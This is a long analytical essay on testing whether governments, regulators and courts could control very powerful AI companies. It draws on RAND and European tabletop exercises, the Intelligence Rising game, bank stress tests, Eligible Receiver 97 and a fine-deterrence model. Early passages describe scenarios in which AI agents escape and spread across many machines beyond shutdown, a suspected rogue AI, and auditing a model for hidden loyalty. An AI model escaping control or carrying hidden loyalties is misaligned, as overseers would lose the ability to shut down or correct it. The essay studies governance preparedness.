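All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk or how to coordinate a shutdown with the companies that made and ran them, some of which would be foreign. Two groups discussed building shutdown switches into products but raised concerns about security and civil rights.

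These doubts limit how far a government can rely on cutting off an AI company's electricity to stop it. Officials can find and isolate a data centre, and players thought it sensible to isolate compromised ones whoever was to blame. But once AI agents have spread to machines with many different owners, officials can't stop them all by cutting the power in one place.

Players also noted that most AI talent works in the private sector, so the government might need a partnership with AI companies to analyse the agents. It would also depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information. The scenario gave these companies no reason to refuse, delay or demand something in return. A company whose own agents had escaped might have one, because helping could expose it to lawsuits.

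The players' preferred response depended heavily on who had launched the attack. They wanted to deter further aggression around Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help with containment if it was a rogue AI, and they thought doing both would be very hard. The four groups played in 2025. A milder problem of identifying who was responsible arose the next year, when outside investigators could not clearly trace all the AI agents they found on government websites to OpenAI.

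RAND has also examined slower crises. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 on two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society. In nearly every game, players from government, business and civil society warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. The players' agreement that economic disruption would be severe is weak evidence of how likely it is, since the designers chose it as the subject, but their doubts about the tools for dealing with it are more informative.

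A related RAND report, Cibralic, Predd and Girven's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (2026), draws on five exercises as well as interviews and earlier research. It finds that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of advanced AI in time, partly because private companies do most of the research. It suggests that large customers, investors and insurers should reward developers for managing risks well. This could help only while AI companies need customers, capital and insurance.

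### A national champion in three European countries

The clearest example of indispensability comes from exercises with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

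In the scenario, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that made it. To act against the company, the government would have to admit a failure of oversight and accept the political and economic harm of turning against a strategic asset.

The ministers had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they had to rely on the company's voluntary and possibly biased risk assessments. They also had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

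The government was reluctant to act because it had tied its own reputation and economic plans to FlowGPT's developer. The developer did not threaten anyone or use a large legal team to shield itself.

One proposal from the exercises was for governments to use funding and contracts as leverage to get more information from developers. Officials would have to write disclosure requirements into the contract at the start, since a minister who has just promoted a national champion will find it awkward to add conditions later.

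In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Any leverage the government had over FlowGPT's maker does not help it control a model that anyone can download. In a real case since then, a hacker allegedly used similar Chinese-developed models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, according to Curi's *Scoop* (2026), an Axios report citing the security firm CrowdStrike.

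### Companies as players

Players in these RAND scenarios act for governments, so the companies only follow the script. Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build transformative AI, lets players run the companies too. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reflect on 43 games that three of them led between September 2020 and July 2024.

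In the basic design, two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each team has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, in its own words, and divides its AI research effort among projects. Teams can keep these choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

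In most games, AI companies advanced faster than governments could plan for or regulate. Governments usually acted only after problems appeared, and some that took firm early action on safety later turned to other goals. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it in their own research. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret.

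The facilitators find that corporate and national interests overlap most on speed. The US government tends to focus on competing with China, and companies on developing AI quickly. In most games, governments therefore raced by funding their companies, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. American companies generally sided with the American government and Chinese companies with the Chinese one. Cooperation on safety usually required a government to impose it, through nationalisation or a partnership. Even then, teams struggled to trust one another and often cheated.

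These results support the worry that a government might protect its leading company out of fear of a rival. But the game's design partly produced them. The facilitators explain that they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The more informative result is that players acting for governments, many of whom knew a lot about AI, so often failed to act in time.

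The facilitator also has to decide whether an attempt to nationalise a company succeeds, and the three facilitators handled this somewhat differently. This is the most important moment in the game for studying whether institutions can control a powerful company, and its outcome depends on one person's judgement. In early versions, the designers tried adding teams that neither developed AI nor governed it directly. These teams could do little and rarely changed the outcome, so the later game concentrated on governments and companies. The later game therefore can't show what an independent court, a newspaper or a union would contribute.

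Some patterns from the games can be checked against later events. In the games, American companies and leaders often clashed over autonomous weapons but settled by trading policy concessions or resources. This matches the Department of War's 2026 dispute with Anthropic and its deal with OpenAI, but not Anthropic's refusal to settle. The games also portrayed companies as neglecting safety in private, which fits poorly with OpenAI's decision that year to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Two cases are far too few to measure how well the games predict anything, especially since a few dozen games produce many patterns to pick from.

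### What the results can support

Role-play is good at exposing missing authority. A written plan can call for the government to shut down dangerous systems without specifying who would give the order or under which law, and nobody may notice the gap until someone playing a minister asks. If such a gap appears even once, it is worth checking the real plan for it. Players can also expose an assumption by disagreeing about it. In Robot Insurgency, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that the civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

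A count of outcomes across runs is much weaker evidence. Suppose players failed in all four runs of a scenario. Runs with the same script and facilitators aren't independent, but even if they were, a game that players win 53% of the time would produce four failures in a row about one time in twenty. A game that players win 7% of the time would produce 43 failures in a row about as often. But these are success rates in the game, which its designers could have raised by making the crisis easier.

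The choice of players also matters. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One of the four groups had a single person with government experience and nine junior analysts. RAND mostly invited officials who worked on AI, had an interest in it or came from agencies it might affect. A real cabinet might know less about AI, though it would have far more staff to call on.

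Intelligence Rising had a similar bias. Five of its 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risks. At least 39 games included someone working, or training to work, in AI development or governance. The three lead facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote up their impressions. They had filled in a record form for only 17 games, so much of the study relies on memory. They acknowledge most of these problems.

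Players also have little to lose. Someone playing a minister can act against a national champion without hearing from its workers or losing an election. Nobody can offer the player a job at the company or spend five years lobbying the minister's department. Exercises probably understate capture, because it usually takes longer to develop than the few hours an exercise lasts. They may also overstate confusion, because players who meet for the first time lack the routines of a real government.

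A more systematic design could address some of these weaknesses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Elizabeth Bartels's classification of policy games, which includes two relevant types. System exploration games show how experts think a problem works, while alternative conditions games vary the circumstances and compare players' decisions. RAND's exercises so far mostly resemble the first type. Smith and colleagues plan to move towards the second by giving some players in future exercises the ability to trace a cyberattack quickly, to see whether it helps.

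### A company as the opponent

None of these RAND, European or Intelligence Rising exercises makes a company the opponent of the institutions that are supposed to govern it.

| Exercise | Whom the players represent | What the AI company does |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | US security officials | Claims to have AGI and asks for support |
| Robot Insurgency | US security officials | Has expertise that the government needs |
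| German, Dutch and French exercises | Cabinet members | Makes a model that criminals misuse |
| Intelligence Rising | Governments and companies | Races its rivals and sometimes breaks promises in secret |

Intelligence Rising comes closest to testing whether governance institutions would hold against far more powerful companies, because its companies can deceive a government. But they do so to win a race, and no team plays a court or regulator trying to enforce an order against a company.

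RAND's format also leaves out companies far more powerful than today's. Smith and colleagues set their exercises 12 to 18 months ahead and tell players to assume that technology and world politics haven't changed significantly, apart from what the scenario specifies. This keeps the crisis believable for officials, but it means that the companies players face are like today's and still obey the police.

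Role-playing exercises can simulate a powerful domestic opponent. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran five exercises with 175 participants about an authoritarian US president. An exercise about a company would need a different script, because a company has no legal authority over officials and would have to rely on money, secrecy or a service they can't do without.

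AI companies are rehearsing how governments might act against them. Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately planned for a public and political revolt after an AI disaster, most likely a cyberattack. Their planners expected Democrats to try to shut down AI quickly after the 2026 midterm elections, but to struggle because Congress understands AI poorly and the economy depends on AI investment. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

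This planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and the companies hope to shape the laws that leaders turn to after a disaster. Preparing for a crisis is sensible, and legislators may benefit from the companies' knowledge. But if the companies have detailed proposals and the government has none, the companies could greatly influence the rules made in the weeks after a disaster.

A government could prepare by running exercises in which one team plays a powerful AI company, with a private goal and the freedom to delay, appeal, hide a model or threaten to withdraw a service. Other teams would play a regulator, a court, the treasury and the military, and people who had no part in designing the exercise would judge the results. The government teams might have to enforce a break-up order against the company that runs their cyberdefences. Running the same crisis again with a second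 supplier available would show whether dependence on the company had changed their decision. A quantitative stress test could then vary the degree of dependence more finely.

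## Stress tests: how to find the point at which an institution fails

Bank regulators regularly write down a severe hypothetical scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculate whether each bank would survive it. The method doesn't require predicting that the scenario will occur, so it also suits questions about companies that don't yet exist.

### The 2009 test of American banks

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators began testing the country's 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system. More than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists took part (Bernanke 2009, *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*).

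The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) explains how supervisors stress-tested banks. The baseline scenario followed the consensus forecast for the next two years, and the "more adverse" scenario assumed a deeper and longer recession. Each bank estimated its own losses, and supervisors checked the estimates against independent benchmarks. In the more adverse scenario, the banks could lose $600 billion. Their loan losses would reach 9.1%, a higher two-year rate than in the worst years of the 1930s.

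The regulators then calculated how much capital each bank would need to end 2010 above a set minimum. (Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything.) Ten of the 19 banks fell short, by a combined $185 billion. By the time the regulators published the results in May, asset sales, other measures and good earnings had reduced the shortfall to $74.6 billion. The ten banks had a month to write a plan and until early November to carry it out. In November, the Dallas Fed (2009) reported that they had raised their common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, by more than $77 billion.

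All 19 banks met the legal minimum at the end of 2008, so their compliance didn't show which of them would fail in a worse recession. Similarly, today's record of companies obeying court orders can't show how a much stronger company would respond to one.

The US Treasury had also offered capital to any bank that could not raise enough privately, and later researchers considered this offer critical to the test's credibility. Officials who test a court or a regulator will need a similar remedy ready, because they have little reason to publish a weakness that nobody plans to fix.

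### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed until they failed

An earlier American stress test went badly wrong. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies created by Congress that buy and guarantee home loans, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them by mid-2008. A small agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), spent almost a decade designing a test of whether the companies could survive ten years of bad conditions. When the test took effect in 2002, prominent economists judged that a company that met its standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

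Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported more capital than their regulator's stress test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructed the test for the companies' most common type of loan and found several faults.

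One problem was that OFHEO never updated its model. It had estimated the risk of default from loans made between 1979 and 1997, when a borrower with a very small deposit was about four times as likely to default as one with a large deposit. By the end of 2008, the ratio had risen to 16. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times what the model predicted.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would fall by 11%, as they had in one region in the 1980s, and only after rising slightly for two and a half years. National house prices actually fell by 18%. The table shows when estimated losses would first have exceeded the legal minimum capital under different versions of the test.

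| Model | OFHEO's house-price scenario | The fall that actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated every quarter, with more data on borrowers and local conditions | Second quarter of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 |

Updating the model would have given five more quarters of warning, and using the harsher scenario would have given three. Updating the model was the more realistic improvement, because OFHEO could have done it with data available at the time, while nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. Frame and colleagues don't treat the mild scenario as proof of a bad test, since protecting the companies against every conceivable crash might have cost more than it was worth.

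Even the improved test showed the companies as healthy until shortly before the crash, because it covered only loans they already had. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. OFHEO had left out future business because any assumption about it would be speculative. A test of whether a court could control an AI company would have the same flaw if it covered only the company's current products and staff.

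The political strength of the two companies helps explain why OFHEO did not change the test. They spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year and could not sue on its own behalf. After it investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, a provision in its 2005 budget required the agency to replace its director before it could spend the money.

The law also required OFHEO to describe the test in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. OFHEO published every equation, so each change would have meant another round of public comment and another fight with the companies. The companies could also take on risks they knew the model would fail to capture.

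### Changes to the Federal Reserve's test

The Federal Reserve tests large banks every year and uses the results to set how much capital they must hold. On September 30, 2026, it announced changes meant to make the test more transparent and its results less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). According to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026), the Fed's board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on the scenarios and models each year and to average each bank's results over two years.

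The banks had pushed for such changes. In December 2024, groups representing JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and other banks sued the Federal Reserve for more transparency and a larger say in the test, according to 鲍's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The averaging starts in 2028. The Federal Reserve expects it and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Two provisions of the final rules came from public comments, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*.

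Michael Barr, the only board member to vote against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. Banking associations replied that openness makes the test more accurate and helps banks plan. They have a point, because outsiders can't correct a mistake in a model they can't see. The new rules also provide for regular revision, unlike OFHEO's frozen test. But a bank that knows the scenario in advance can arrange its business to do well in that scenario while staying exposed to others. Banks also have more money and more reason than anyone else to comment on each revision.

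Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any other test since a reform in 2020. The banks may have been stronger or the test may have been easier, and we can't tell which from the result alone.

A test of a governance institution should be easier to keep confidential than a bank stress test. A bank can reasonably ask to see the model that decides how much capital it must hold, but a company has no such claim to see how a regulator checks itself for weaknesses.

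### Starting from failure

In an ordinary stress test, an official who is cautious or frightened may choose a mild scenario. A reverse stress test avoids this by starting from failure and working back to the conditions that would cause it. Suppose a bank's capital equals 8% of its assets. An ordinary test might apply a loss of 5% of assets, which the bank would survive. In a reverse test, the bank's managers start from a loss of 8%, which would wipe out its capital, and look for events that could cause such a loss. British regulators began requiring banks to run reverse stress tests after the 2008 crisis.

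For a court, failure might mean that a company ignores a court order and nothing happens. Testers then work backwards to possible causes. The police may be unable to enter the company's data centres, or the government may have told them not to because it needs the company's AI. Each cause needs a different repair. The method still depends on the testers' imagination, so they can miss some causes.

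### Attacking a real network

The US military found weaknesses more directly in June 1997, in a four-day exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, posed as hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba (Martelle 2018, *Eligible Receiver 97*). Its members came from the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service. The attack on power grids and emergency phone lines in eight cities was a tabletop game (Security Magazine, *Four Days in June*), but the team did break into the computers of the military's Pacific Command.

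The attackers used ordinary equipment and tools anyone could find on the internet, and they seriously disrupted the military's ability to command its forces. One of the team's leaders recalled that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that the team had done only about 30% of what it could have.

Officers in the exercise also could not easily tell a crime from an attack by a foreign state, so they did not know whether the police or the military should respond. Within months, real hackers broke into military networks in an incident known as Solar Sunrise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in a briefing that the incident confirmed the exercise's findings and that the legal issues remained unresolved. In December 1998 the Defense Department set up its first joint command for defending computer networks, which later grew into US Cyber Command.

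Much of this account comes from participants who have campaigned to declassify the records, many of which remain heavily censored. Still, a real break-in is stronger evidence than a tabletop exercise, because no facilitator decides whether the attack succeeds.

The Agency's hackers could imitate foreign hackers because they had similar skills. No red team can imitate a company whose AI is years ahead of everyone else's, but an exercise can create a similar gap by weakening the defender. For example, auditors could search for a hidden loyalty in a current model using only two-year-old AI. If they fail, the regulator learns roughly how far ahead a company can get before audits stop working.

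### Proposals to test AI governance

Several proposals from 2026 would apply these methods to AI. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes that the US government organise exercises modelled on Eligible Receiver. Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, and specialist security firms would try to corrupt models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year. By the third year, the exercises could become mandatory for frontier developers that have large federal contracts or that the government has designated as critical infrastructure.

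These exercises would test how well a company can keep outsiders and disloyal staff from tampering with its models. They would not show whether the government could stop the company's own leaders from making the models loyal to those leaders. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the detailed results to avoid helping attackers, but this would also make it harder for the public to check whether anyone has fixed the problems.

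*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts bank capital rules to AI. Riskier systems would need larger safety buffers, such as more outside testing, tighter isolation or slower deployment. One measure of risk multiplies a model's training compute by scores for its autonomy and reach. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy score of 0.5 and a reach score of 0.2 would have a risk figure of 10. If its developer connected it to many more systems, raising its reach score to 0.8, the figure would be 40.

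Companies could manipulate such scores, as banks have done with their own estimates of risk. Bank regulators responded by requiring a bank's own calculation to be at least 72.5% of a standard one. Mehta proposes a similar standard calculation for AI but acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. Central banks can lend to a failing bank, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a dangerous AI system that has already spread. The proposal also assumes that major AI companies obey the rules, so it doesn't address companies that break them, which is the case that matters most here.

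*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026), a consultancy's guide for company boards, offers the most useful of these ideas for testing an institution. It recommends listing every assumption a plan depends on, along with what would prove it false and how good the evidence for it is. An assumption might be documented, tested, inferred from similar cases, merely asserted, contradicted by evidence or unknown. The people responsible for the plan may correct factual errors in the resulting report but may not edit its findings. Nobody has yet tested the method in practice.

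### A procedure for testing an institution

These methods can be combined into a procedure with five steps:

1. Specify the future company's resources. It might have a yearly turnover of $1.2 trillion, about 1% of world output, AI two years ahead of the regulator's, and a contract as the only supplier of the government's cyberdefence.
2. List what the institution relies on, such as evidence, time, money and officials willing to act, and grade the evidence for each.
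3. Raise one kind of power at a time, and keep the others fixed, until the institution fails. Then try combinations.
4. Record what fails first and at what point.
5. Repair that weakness and run the test again against a company that knows about the repair.

The second step will probably reveal some unchecked assumptions. For example, a ministry may believe that another supplier could replace its main AI system within a month, but this is untested until the ministry switches the system off for a day in a planned drill and sees which services stop.

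The company in the test must also be free to change its behaviour. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) similarly argues for simulating AI rules before adopting them, because companies adapt to a rule and may move the harm elsewhere instead of reducing it.

OFHEO's experience suggests that a regulator that depends on the company's political allies for its budget is unlikely to choose a harsh scenario. Whoever runs the test therefore needs secure funding and the right to publish at least their main conclusions.

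### A worked example

Suppose a regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its yearly turnover, the limit for a first offence under the Digital Markets Act. The regulator detects half of all breaches, and each case takes five years. For simplicity, ignore discounting and assume the company profits from the breach for five years whether or not the regulator detects it.

The expected fine is then 5% of one year's turnover. Spread over five years, that comes to 1% a year, so breaking the rule pays once it gains the company more than 1% of its turnover a year. In general, the break-even gain is

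$$g = \frac{p\,q\,f}{t},$$

where *p* is the chance of detection, *q* is the share of the fine that the government ends up collecting, *f* is the maximum fine as a share of turnover and *t* is the length of the case in years.

Turnover does not appear in the formula. A company with a turnover of $10 billion breaks even at a gain of $100 million a year, and one with $1.2 trillion at $12 billion. Because the maximum fine grows with the company, size alone does not make the fine ineffective. But the formula leaves out the cost of escaping the fine. If that cost, X, stayed fixed while S grew, a large enough company would rather escape the fine than pay it, as in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. In this test, such an escape would appear as a fine that the government never imposes or collects.

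Suppose that obeying a particular rule costs the company 0.4% of its turnover a year. The fine deters the company at first, because 0.4% is below the break-even gain of 1%. The table shows how far each factor would have to change, on its own, for breaking the rule to become profitable.

| Kind of power | What it changes | Starting value | The fine fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, through size | Turnover | Any | Never |
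| Economic, through lawyers and appeals | Length of the case | 5 years | Above 12.5 years |
| Informational | Chance of detection | 50% | Below 20% |
| Political | Maximum fine | 10% of turnover | Below 4% |
| Indispensability | Chance that the government imposes the fine | 100% | Below 40% |
| Hard power | Share of the fine that the government can collect | 100% | Below 40% |

Smaller changes can also combine to make the fine too weak to deter. If the case takes eight years, the regulator detects 40% of breaches and the government collects 75% of the fine, the break-even gain falls to 0.375%, and breaking the rule becomes profitable. None of these changes would have been enough alone, so testers who varied only one factor at a time would overestimate how strong the fine is.

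The table shows how far each factor is from failure, but which one gets there first also depends on how fast each is changing. The case over Meta's data transfers took almost ten years from complaint to decision, even before the appeal, so delay is already close to the limit. Detection is harder to judge because nobody can count the breaches that regulators miss.

Indispensability may change much more suddenly. Suppose the company with a turnover of $1.2 trillion faces the maximum fine of $120 billion and threatens to withdraw its cyberdefence. If the government would lose $3 billion a day during the 60 days it needed to switch suppliers, the withdrawal could cost it $180 billion. A government that considered only the money would drop the fine. The break-even gain would then be zero, so any breach that brought the company a gain, however small, would be worthwhile. The company might be bluffing,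 since it would lose revenue too, but officials may not want to take the risk.

### Testing the repair

The best repair depends on what failed. A second supplier that could take over in ten days would reduce the cost of the threat to $30 billion, well below the fine. The testers should then check whether that supplier is really independent. If it runs on the first company's model or in its data centres, the first company could disable both services, leaving the government as exposed as before.

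To deal with delay, legislators could raise the fine by 10% of turnover for each year of the breach. The break-even gain would then be 5% of turnover a year, however long the case took. But after five years the fine would equal half a year's turnover, which might bankrupt the company, and a government that relies on the company couldn't let that happen. This repair may therefore work only against companies the government can do without.

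The fine would be easier to collect if the company had to pay it into a blocked account during its appeal, as Apple did with its disputed Irish taxes. This requirement would help less against a company strong enough to refuse to pay.

The law also has to specify which year's turnover counts. Suppose a fast-growing AI company's turnover doubles every year during a five-year breach, and the breach gains it the same share of turnover each year. With a 50% chance of detection and a fine of 10% of the final year's turnover, the breach is profitable only if it gains more than about 2.6% of turnover a year. If the fine is based on the first year's turnover instead, it is 16 times smaller, and the break-even gain falls to about 0.16%.
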